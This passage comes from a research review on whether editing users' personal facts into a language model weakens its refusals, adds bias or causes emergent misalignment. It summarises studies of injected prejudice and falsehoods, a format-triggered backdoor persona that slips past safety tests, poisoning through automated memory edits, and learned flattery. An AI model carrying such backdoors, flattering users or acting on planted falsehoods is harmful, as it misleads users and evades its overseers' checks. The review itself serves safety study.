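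This argument has two weak points. First, a harmless edit might weaken refusals without pushing towards harm, by disrupting whatever internal signal makes the model refuse. Hazra and colleagues' figures for other topics would include that effect, and they are small, but they cover only a single edit. Second, the formula depends on how much two keys overlap, and human topic labels are a poor guide to that. In *PersonaEdit*, 120 edits drawn from one survey topic changed accuracy on other questions from the same topic by between −11.8 and +22.6 percentage points, depending on the person. Similarity between the model's internal states was a better guide to which answers would change. By this reasoning, a fact about a user who handles explosives in a quarry could affect answers about weapons more than a fact about a tram driver would, though nobody has measured it.

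The form of the request may matter as well. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares how often Llama-2 gives harmful answers in prose and in pseudocode, a rough outline of a computer program. Editing the model widened the gap between the two. When a later layer was edited, the share of harmful pseudocode answers fell for biology and nuclear technology but rose for cyber security and finance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of an edit's content from the effect of editing itself, so it isn't evidence about ordinary facts. It does suggest that a test using only plain questions could understate the harm.

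### A model that passes the usual tests and still chooses badly

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, didn't test refusals either, but found a loss of judgement that standard editing tests don't measure, even though the content of the edits was ordinary.

Many assistants look up documents before answering, and a document may contradict what the model learned in training. The document may be right because the world has changed, or it may be wrong. Anand asked whether writing 1,000 CounterFact facts into a model changes how it chooses between its memory and a document when they disagree about an unedited fact.

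The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anand chose test questions that shared no subject with the edits and kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently. For each one, the model read a passage that either agreed with its memory, gave a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with a bogus appeal to authority. With *q* for the question and *c* for the passage, Anand calculated

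*M*(*q*, *c*) = log *P*(*y*ₐₗₜ | *q*, *c*) − log *P*(*y*ₘₑₘ | *q*, *c*).

Here *y*ₘₑₘ is the answer the model has memorized and *y*ₐₗₜ is a competing answer. The model strongly favours *y*ₐₗₜ when *M* is well above zero and *y*ₘₑₘ when *M* is well below zero. When *M* is near zero, it favours neither strongly, so the distance from zero is a measure of its confidence.

Confidence is useful if the model is most confident when it is right, because an operator can then let it answer the easy cases and abstain on the rest. To test this, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate among the top 10%, 20% and so on, up to all of them. The risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against the share of decisions answered. The area under the curve is small when mistakes are concentrated among the least confident decisions.

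Suppose a model makes ten decisions and gets three wrong. We can calculate the error rate for its most confident decision, then its two most confident, and so on up to all ten. The average of these ten rates is about 0.06 if the mistakes are the three least confident decisions, and about 0.63 if they are the three most confident. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not show the difference.

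Anand's clearest result came from a LoRA trained cautiously on one fact after another. After 1,000 edits, the model's MMLU score was still 62.75%, but the area under its risk-coverage curve had risen by 0.107. Random noise of the same size in the same layers raised the area by only 0.005. The edits also raised the error rate among the quarter of decisions the model was most confident about, from 21.7% to 34.2%.

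MEMIT raised the area by nearly as much, 0.102, and lowered the MMLU score by about two points. General damage to the model doesn't account for this. Anand also added much stronger noise, which cut the MMLU score to 37.25% and raised the area by 0.088, less than either editing method did.

The LoRA model was damaged in at least one respect, since its perplexity on ordinary text tripled from 9.8 to 29.0. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on Mistral the rise in area ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. Most users would need far fewer than 1,000 edits, so the study can't show whether adding three facts has any effect.

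The loss also appeared in ordinary use, when Anand had the models answer questions using retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with the LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. If an operator wrote Ines's new job into the weights but kept an old note about the bakery, the model would have to make a similar choice between the two.

### What this implies for a test of refusals

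Given a harmful request, a model also chooses between possible answers, assigning some probability to an opening such as "I can't help with that" and some to an opening that complies. The usual edit tests don't measure this choice, just as they don't measure the choice between memory and document. Anand mentions that editing disturbs refusals too, but gives no data.

A researcher could adapt the measure by recording the log odds of refusing over complying for a fixed set of requests, before and after editing. The set should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If editing pushed the log odds for harmful and harmless requests closer together, the refusal rate on a standard test might barely change. But small changes of wording would more easily get the model to comply with harmful requests, and it would be more likely to refuse harmless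 ones.

Averages can hide this sort of change. In Anand's pilot run with LoRA, the average shift in the scores was −2.7 but the median was −6.1, because the scores for some facts rose while most fell. The spread of the scores fell by more than half. The cautious LoRA made the model rely more on its memory and MEMIT made it more likely to accept what documents said, but the loss of judgement was about the same size with both methods. Researchers testing refusals would therefore need to count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

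Such a test would also need a check that the model still works. Anand ran five pairings of a model and an editing method for 1,000 edits, using published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Three ended near chance on MMLU, which is 25% for four-option questions: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). All three models still gave the newly written fact every time, and their answers about similar subjects looked normal. A refusal rate from one of these models would be hard to interpret, since gibberish is neither a refusal nor an answer.

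The noise comparison would be worth copying too. If random noise of the same size lowered the refusal rate as much as an edit did, the edit would have weakened refusals only by disturbing the weights. If the noise had no effect, the cause would be something about how edits change the weights.

### Editing papers that use personal facts

The two papers that propose personalising a model through editing come closest to Ines's case, but the side-effect tests they describe don't include refusals.

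Huang and colleagues edited preferences and facts, such as hobbies, jobs, pets and food, into language models. To look for side effects, they tested Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (7 billion) on yes-or-no questions, general knowledge, school mathematics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores, averaged over five edits for each method, barely changed. With ROME on Llama 3, the mathematics score went from 62.0% to 61.5%, and the largest drop on any test was about 1.3 points, for ROME on OLMo 2. They conclude that unintended side effects are low, and the figures support that for knowledge and reasoning after a few edits. But Hazra and colleagues' edited models also kept their MMLU scores while answering far more harmful questions on the edited topic, so unchanged knowledge scores are no evidence about refusals.

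*PersonaEdit* makes far more edits per person, writing up to 200 of each person's survey answers into Llama 3.1 8B. The answers come from 30 people and are mostly about social and political questions. The side-effect tests cover grammar, the sentiment of film reviews, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU. The average score was 62.85% before editing, 62.95% after editing with MEMIT and 62.88% after editing with AlphaEdit.

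ROME's average was also close, at 62.51%, but that result means little because the edits did not work. After ROME edits, the model gave the person's recorded answer to 39.28% of the edited questions, compared with 39.65% for the unedited model.

The missing refusal test is more of a concern because of what these edits contain. In one example, a respondent says she worries a little about being the victim of a terrorist attack, and the edit takes "victim of a terrorist attack" as its subject. Most of the change would fall on requests with similar keys, and some of those may be requests the model should refuse. An opinion about terrorism is closer to such requests than a sesame allergy is. Nobody has checked whether the edit affects them.

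### Harmless fine-tuning is a closer warning for some methods

Direct evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals comes from fine-tuning rather than from factual edits. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, on film reviews labelled by sentiment, and on computer code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety.

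These results don't transfer directly to ROME or MEMIT. Fine-tuning takes many steps and can change weights throughout the model, whereas ROME changes one matrix once.

Huang and colleagues found that models edited with ROME reliably recalled a preference when asked about it directly, but did badly on reworded questions, indirect questions and requests for recommendations. A form of fine-tuning that trains only on the words of the target answer did much better on those. An operator who followed their results might therefore choose this fine-tuning method, which is much closer to the technique that has weakened refusals in other studies.

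One fact is a tiny training set compared with 100 examples. But Huang and colleagues found that edits generalise better when each preference is written in several variants, using synonyms such as "cycling", "biking" and "pedaling". They used up to nine variants per preference, so a dozen preferences could amount to 108 examples if each variant counts as one. The comparison is loose because the variants are short phrases, whereas the earlier studies used full questions and answers. Huang and colleagues' method would supply the data and models for a proper test, which would need only a set of harmful requests in addition.

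## Do edits make a model more biased or give it harmful leanings?

An edited model could refuse every dangerous request and still treat some people worse than others. Some researchers write neutral facts about people into a model and check for unintended harm. Others deliberately write in a prejudice or a falsehood and test how far it spreads. The deliberate experiments can't settle Ines's case. Even if someone can plant a prejudice that spreads to unrelated answers, it doesn't follow that recording her new job would make the model prejudiced.

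### Neutral facts about public figures

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, came closest to testing personal facts. Their dataset, SeeSaw-CF, has 3,516 edits, each of which changes one fact about a named person: field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. They chose these facts partly because people do switch careers, emigrate and transition. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT, MEND and a constrained form of fine-tuning, and used MEMIT on the base and instruction-trained versions of 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and Mistral models.

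One test looks at what an edit does to bystanders. Suppose an edit changes the native language of Thomas Stieltjes, a Dutch mathematician, to English. The software then asks about people whose native language really is English, such as Barack Obama, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

*D* = *P*(English | Obama) − *P*(Dutch | Obama).

The score is *D* after the edit minus *D* before it. If the model gave English 0.7 and Dutch 0.1 before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards, the score is −0.2, so the model has become less confident in a true fact about somebody else. Halevy and colleagues used Wikidata to tag the bystanders by race, region and gender, and averaged the scores within each group. Here are the averages by race for GPT-J after citizenship edits.

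| Bystanders | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| East Asian | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Jewish | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| South Asian | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Latine | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| White | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

MEND did the most damage, and the damage varied by region. The average fell by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, but by only 0.02 for North Americans. This is the paper's clearest evidence of unequal harm, but it comes from a narrow set of countries, since 77 of the 90 citizenships in the dataset are European, six are Asian and two are African.

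The pattern differs for other facts and methods. Fine-tuning on birthplaces lowered scores by 0.12 for both white and Jewish bystanders and by 0.03 for East Asian bystanders. After MEMIT edits to native language, scores fell most for Western Europeans (0.08), then for people from the Middle East (0.07), and rose for South Asians. So the paper's summary, which singles out Asian and African people, fits MEND's citizenship edits much better than it fits the results as a whole.

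Some of the figures also conflict. For GPT-J edited with MEMIT, one table of results by region shows confidence rising after gender and birthplace edits, and another shows it falling by the same amounts. Halevy and colleagues conclude that gender edits reduce confidence in the gender of Asian, Black and Latine people, but their breakdown by race shows a rise for every group it covers.

Confidence fell more often in the other models than in GPT-J, but by less. With MEMIT, it fell in 22 of 73 combinations of group and fact for the instruction-trained Mistral, compared with 9 for GPT-J. Most of the falls in the Llama and Mistral models were under 0.01.

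The test has a gap because it counts any rise in confidence as harmless. When an edit changes a man's gender to female, the test covers only women, so a model that had started calling everybody female would score extremely well. After MEND edits to gender, the score rose by 0.89 or more for every racial group.

### Jobs and descriptions after an edit

Halevy and colleagues also tested whether editing one kind of fact makes a model less accurate on another. GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of prompts before any gender edits, 7% after edits with MEMIT and 2% after edits with MEND. With MEMIT, accuracy on field of work fell by 31 to 33 percentage points in the base Llama 2 and both Mistral models, but by 6 in the chat version of Llama 2.

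The paper interprets these drops as a sign of gender and nationality bias. That may be right, but accuracy alone can't show it, because it doesn't measure which wrong jobs the model chose. A model that changed female physicists to actors would get the same score as one that changed them to geologists. Accuracy on citizenship also fell after edits to a person's job, by 8 points in GPT-J with MEMIT, so some of the loss is probably general damage. It is also unclear whose jobs the test covers. The paper describes the questions as being about the edited person, but there are exactly as many of them as there are bystander prompts (29,000 for gender edits), which suggests that they are about other people.

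The most worrying results come from free text. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after a MEMIT edit. They scored each kind of flaw 1 if it was worse after the edit, −1 if it was worse before and 0 if there was no difference. These are the averages, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Fact edited | Sexism | Xenophobia | Religion inserted | Racism | Classism |
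|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.023 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| Gender | 0.509* | −0.009 | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Citizenship | 0.004 | 0.172* | 0.081* | 0.059* | 0.051* |

Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits moved people from Europe to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. After one of these edits, GPT-J began its description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow by calling him "a female cat". The annotators used a broad definition of sexism that included tying women to certain professions and dwelling on their family life.

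The edits recorded only that somebody was a woman or a citizen of another country, so the prejudice came from the model. A neutral fact can therefore bring out prejudice in what a model writes about that person, at least in GPT-J edited with MEMIT. In a spot-check of the other two methods, fine-tuning often failed to implant the fact, and MEND often left the model incoherent.

GPT-3.5 also rated about 59,000 pairs, covering all the kinds of edit together. For MEMIT, its ratings showed a clear rise in xenophobia (0.192) but almost none in sexism (0.005). Pooling gender edits with the others would dilute their effect, and GPT-3.5 had different instructions from the human annotators, so neither set of ratings is a very good check on the other.

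### From Stieltjes to Ines

The people in SeeSaw-CF are public figures, and a model has learned a good deal about them in training. An edit that makes Schawlow a woman contradicts what the model learned, and some of the strange text may come from that conflict. The unedited model has no record of Ines for an edit to contradict, which should help. But to describe her, the edited model would have only the new fact and whatever it associates with tram drivers, women, or her nationality. Whether that makes stereotyped descriptions more or less likely than they were for Schawlow is an open question that the dataset can't answer.

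The results are fairly reassuring for the fact Ines wants to update, her job. Job edits produced no significant change in any of the flaws the annotators looked for, and in GPT-J they barely changed the scores for bystanders. A user who had emigrated or transitioned would have much more reason to worry. Halevy and colleagues make this point about transgender women, who would need the kind of edit that had the worst results. The dataset doesn't cover allergies or doctors, so it offers no direct evidence on her other two facts.

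### Writing in a prejudice on purpose

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, treated editing as a form of attack. They tested five instruction-trained models of 7 or 8 billion weights with three methods: ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, and putting the new statement in the prompt. They took prejudiced sentences, such as the claim that a student who is bad at maths is female, from BBQ, a bias test of the kind described earlier, in which the right answer is "unknown".

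After each edit, the model was asked the question that the sentence answers, then a reworded version of it. The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the prejudiced answer before and after a ROME edit.

| Model | Gender, same question | Gender, reworded | Race, same question | Race, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44 → 92 | 52 → 72 | 15 → 100 | 30 → 93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 12 → 88 | 12 → 24 | 22 → 96 | 19 → 96 |
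| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 20 → 92 | 8 → 44 | 30 → 82 | 22 → 85 |
| Alpaca 7B | 76 → 96 | 52 → 84 | 59 → 89 | 74 → 85 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20 → 96 | 0 → 24 | 22 → 96 | 19 → 89 |

There is therefore good evidence that an edit can introduce prejudice into small models. However, gender prejudice often disappeared when the questions were reworded. Vicuna gave the prejudiced answer to 96% of the original questions but only 24% of the reworded ones.

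Chen and colleagues also edited false statements into models. They used 100 that contradict common sense, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and 100 that use rare scientific terms. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 gave the false answer for 90% of the common-sense falsehoods, up from 1%, and for 52% of the scientific ones. Results varied a lot between models. With the same method, Alpaca gave the false answer for only 45% of the common-sense falsehoods.

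### Does the prejudice spread?

The most quoted claim in Chen and colleagues' paper is that editing a single prejudiced sentence into a model makes it less fair overall, and they call the damage catastrophic. They took five sentences for each of five kinds of prejudice (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability), edited them in one at a time, and measured a bias score on questions of all five kinds. When they used ROME to write a sentence about gender into Llama 3, the average score rose for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had similar effects, while putting the sentence in the prompt raised the general scores much less.

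The measurements are too rough to show that edits make a model more biased, because the effect depended heavily on the sentence used for the edit. Llama 3's bias score for race had a standard deviation of 21.8 points across the five gender sentences after fine-tuning and 11.6 points after editing with ROME. For Mistral v0.1, the standard deviations were 1.8 and 4.3 points.

The test also seems to have been small. The dataset has 25 to 27 prejudiced items of each kind, and several of the reported standard deviations are exactly 1.6 or 2.0 points. A 25-question test, where each answer is worth 4 points, would produce these values if one or two of the five edits changed a single answer.

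The definition of bias matters even more. The score is the share of answers that don't amount to "unknown", so a model that picks the man half the time and the woman half the time gets the worst possible score, although it favours neither. So does a model that answers with nonsense, because the judge is told to count anything other than an admission of uncertainty as biased. Each edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, so it may have taught the model to stop saying "unknown" in general. That would raise the score on race and religion without making the model any more hostile to anyone. It would still be a harm, since a model that guesses who committed a crime is unreliable, but it is a different harm from prejudice that spreads.

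Chen and colleagues also used the same methods to correct ordinary factual errors in Llama 3, then tested the edited model's general knowledge and reasoning. But they report bias scores only for the prejudiced sentences, so Ines can't compare them with a neutral edit. If the corrections had raised the bias score as much as the prejudiced sentences did, the cause would be editing itself, and writing Ines's tram job into a model could raise it too. If the corrections had left the score unchanged, the cause would be the prejudiced content, and Ines would have less reason to worry.

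### False facts in a chain of reasoning

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to reason with a false fact edited into it. On Llama 3, a ROME edit made the model give the false answer 99% of the time, up from 22%. When a question needed several facts in sequence, the model reached the answer that follows from the false one only 21% of the time, up from 16%. The model rarely used the false fact in its reasoning, much as portability tests have found for harmless edits.

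Edits that reflected real changes scored higher than edits that inserted false facts. On questions about real changes, ROME scored 46% on Llama 3. Mao and colleagues suggest that models absorb plausible changes more easily, and a change of job is very plausible. But the questions about real changes were also easier, since about three-quarters of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about false facts.

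Their figures for collateral damage are worse than those in earlier work. Only 42% of Llama 3's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after ROME edits, and 37% after MEMIT. Checking whether answers stay the same is a stricter test than that of Meng and colleagues, who checked only which of two answers the model preferred. Scores on the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by little more than a point after ROME edits, so those tests would again have missed the damage.

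*EditRisk-Bench* also covers bias, using Chen and colleagues' 127 prejudiced sentences, but it reports no bias score and so doesn't replicate the claim about overall fairness. Its knowledge and reasoning results for prejudiced edits on Llama 3 match theirs to two decimal places, so they don't appear to be new measurements. The benchmark also offers little evidence about recent models. The newest model whose weights Mao and colleagues edited was Qwen2.5, from 2024. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, but gave it the false facts in its prompt.

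### The case that editing is dangerous

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that knowledge editing is a serious and neglected safety risk. The tools are free and easy to use, and ROME needs only one example per fact, while LoRA typically needs hundreds. Websites that host models let anyone upload an altered version and don't check what changed.

Their best argument is a reply to the objection that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, so editing adds nothing new. Many methods for detecting these problems look for patterns across a model's answers, so they could miss an edited model that misleads people on one subject and behaves normally on every other. Chen and colleagues' results support this, but only for general ability. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 scored 62.4% before editing, 62.0% after a prejudiced ROME edit and 59.9% after a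 harmless correction. The differences are within the noise, and the harmless edit lowered the score more than the prejudiced one.

The argument that harmful edits are hard to detect conflicts with the argument that they spread bias. If editing in one prejudiced sentence really does damage fairness broadly, an ordinary bias test should catch it. The edits that are hardest to catch are those that don't affect other topics. Youssef and colleagues use both arguments, and also cite Hazra and colleagues as showing that a harmful edit affects other topics, though the measured effect was tiny.

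All of this concerns attackers, and an operator who stores a user's sesame allergy isn't one. But the paper becomes relevant if the operator automates the process. Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that most people use commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't change, and answer mainly by pointing to users who run open models and to dishonest employees. A memory system that turns whatever appears in a conversation into a weight edit would give attackers another way to alter the model. Someone who got a false statement into Ines's conversation, for instance through a document she pasted, could have it written into her copy of the model without having access to the weights. In a shared model, the false statement would reach the other users too.

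## Can harmless facts change the model's character?

In early 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests whose answers contained hidden security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow data.

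Unlike insecure code, Ines's facts are harmless, so her question is whether harmless training material can have a similar effect. In some experiments it does. Harmless details can together describe a terrible person, whom the model then imitates. Training can also make a model state things that conflict with what it already represents as true, and this conflict seems to make it behave dishonestly in other contexts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, usually with LoRA, so it applies more directly to a personal adapter than to a ROME or MEMIT edit.

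### Ninety details from one life

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's life. In one, a user asks the assistant for its favourite music and it answers "Wagner". Each detail is harmless and would fit plenty of other people. After fine-tuning on all 90, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

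Much duller data also produced strange results. In one dataset of 208 examples, the assistant answers requests for a bird species with nineteenth-century names that people no longer use. The trained model behaved as if it were living in that century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and putting the number of American states at 38. Another dataset trains the model to name only Israeli dishes when a user asks for a dish, and its answers to political questions became partisan in Israel's favour. The food result is the closest to personalisation, since a taste in food is the sort of thing a user wants an assistant to remember. Some of the experiments also worked on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

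Betley and colleagues explain the results with Bayes' rule. If *H* is a guess about what kind of speaker the assistant is and *D* is the training data, then

*P*(*H* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *H*) × *P*(*H*).

A modern assistant would almost never give only obsolete bird names, so the data are strong evidence for a nineteenth-century speaker. But a modern speaker who uses old names only for birds would explain the data equally well, so the choice between the two depends on the prior, *P*(*H*). GPT-4.1's original training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and probably no modern speakers of that kind. Betley and colleagues present this as an explanation after the fact and have no theory that predicts which datasets will have this effect.

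By the same reasoning, the number of facts matters. Suppose, to take made-up figures, that each biographical detail is three times as likely to come from Hitler as from an ordinary speaker, and that the details are independent. Three details then favour Hitler by 27 to 1, which a low prior easily outweighs. Ninety favour him by about 10⁴³ to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but a few scattered facts should still be much weaker evidence for the Hitler persona.

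The details also have to point to one person. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, put up to 32 first-person biographical facts about a historical figure into the prompt of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The model then internally represented that figure's mistaken beliefs as closer to the truth than other false statements on the same topics. Neutral facts of the same length didn't have this effect, nor did facts shuffled in from other people's lives. The experiment changed only the prompt, not the weights, but it is the nearest thing to a control for Ines, whose facts match no one in the model's training data.

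In another variant, Betley and colleagues gave the Hitler examples a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset in which 97% of the examples were ordinary, well-behaved answers. The trained model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used the format and normally otherwise, so a safety test without the format would have missed the change.

### How much of a persona is it?

"Persona" may be too generous a word. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked each model 175 clear questions 20 times over. A judge model then sorted the 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single speaker could sincerely give both. They measured the spread as

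*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions a model holds. Twenty compatible answers give 1, and an even split between two identities gives 2.

Unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Narrow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 raised *H* by between 0.10 and 0.85, which would put the most erratic model at roughly two and a half. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code who it was 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test of self-description, in which most emergently misaligned models gave varied accounts of themselves and often named the wrong developer.

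So narrow training seems to weaken a model's identity more than it gives it a new one. This makes it less likely that a model reasons from a user's facts to a settled character, though for an operator, an assistant that is sometimes hostile is hardly better than one that always is. Graham and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary data into the training set restored consistency in models fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers, though they ran only a few such trials.

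### Is a fact about the user a fact about the model?

The answers in the Hitler dataset describe the assistant, whereas a memory system would train the model on facts about Ines, by having it answer "You're allergic to sesame" or complete "Ines is allergic to". Nobody seems to have tested whether a model distinguishes facts about itself from facts about its user. Testing this would mean training one copy of a model on ninety answers that begin with "I" and another copy on the same details beginning with "you", then asking both the same questions about identity and values.

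Several experiments suggest that it matters who is speaking in the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the internal features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents didn't reliably misalign it, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses generated from the same content did.

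*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap without changing any weights. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions when its prompt presented harmful financial advice as the assistant's earlier replies. Presenting the same text as documents lowered the misalignment rate by 30 percentage points, to under 1%. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), a model trained on stories with contrasting characters later behaved like the character who most resembled an AI assistant. A tram driver with a sesame allergy doesn't resemble an AI assistant much, which suggests that the model would be unlikely to copy her.

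Other results are less reassuring. Graham and colleagues trained their own version of the Hitler model and found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" When they trained on the version with the distinctive format, the model showed the same confusion whenever that format appeared. They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context, not that it believes it is Hitler. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how models keep track of several people in one prompt. It found that traits the user or the assistant claimed for themselves had nearly the same internal form as traits of third parties, with no special place for information about "me".

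Third-person descriptions can also change behaviour. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers every question in German. The training data contained only descriptions, with no German conversations. A model prompted as Pangolin then replied in German, according to the summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). A model can evidently act on a description once the prompt indicates that the description applies to it.

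These results suggest that Ines's facts are more likely to turn up occasionally in the wrong place than to alter the model's values. For example, her assistant might claim to have a sesame allergy itself. The risk rises if the system trains the model to speak in her voice. The method in *PersonaEdit* does something like this, because its edits make the model give a person's own answers to survey questions.

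### Traits inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, but training on correct answers to the same questions did not. The result for correct answers matters for Ines because a memory system normally writes true information into the model.

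To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into a small number of active features, each ideally standing for something a person could recognise. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 that had increased most, and tested whether adding or subtracting each one changed the model's behaviour. Of the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most powerful was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models, along with less activity in features tied to safety and to being an assistant.

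On this account, a narrow dataset becomes dangerous by strengthening traits the model already learned from its original training text. Statements about Ines's doctor have no obvious connection with those traits. Training an adapter on Ines's own writing might carry more risk. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if fine-tuning left the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary human writing therefore seems to be a much weaker cause of misalignment than wrong answers generated by a model.

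### When a trained trait spreads

Two studies from 2026 measure how far a trait spreads once a model has learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to each show one of four habits, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins. The goblin habit comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a nerdy persona, and a chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

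Zhao and colleagues taught each model its habit under one of 15 system prompts, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, then tested it under the others. To measure how closely the habit was tied to its training prompt, they subtracted its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more the habit was limited to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

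A personal adapter would normally learn under the assistant's everyday prompt, which is where traits spread most. Later instructions don't fully cancel these traits. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, and it accepted all of them. An instruction to refuse lowered acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the untrained model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how often a trait learned on one topic shows up on another. They trained five open models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. For a given pair of domains, the results fell close to a single line:

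Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 54% of questions in the other domain, and a model at 50% would do so for about 31%. Weaker training moves a model down the line but changes α and β little.

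Flattery, by contrast, was about as common in new domains as in the training domain. Restricting training to the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers but not of flattery. An operator might accidentally teach flattery if every training example showed the assistant agreeing with the user's tastes, though neither study tested personal preferences.

The amount of training data matters less when the data has a strong message than when it is bland. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and tested it for manipulative and callous traits. Most shifts in these traits stayed within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The 90 Hitler answers must total no more than a few thousand tokens per pass. Three facts about Ines, even in a dozen wordings each, are closer to the Hitler set in size but to the mathematics in content.

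### Stating what the model represents as false

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models on answers that were false but harmless. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to be more wrong. A judge model scored how wrong each answer was, and they sorted the answers into five levels.

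| Level of wrongness | A sum whose answer is 108 | Where to see the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 110 | Madrid |
| Middle | 324 | London |
| Worst | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026, on each level separately and asked it unrelated open-ended questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. In all four domains, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute.

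One way to measure a model's "belief" is to give it a multiple-choice question and record how much probability it places on the true answer. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones from the numbers the model computes as it reads them. After training, the Qwen models wrote the wrong answers in free-form text but still preferred the right ones in multiple choice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suspect that it causes the misalignment.

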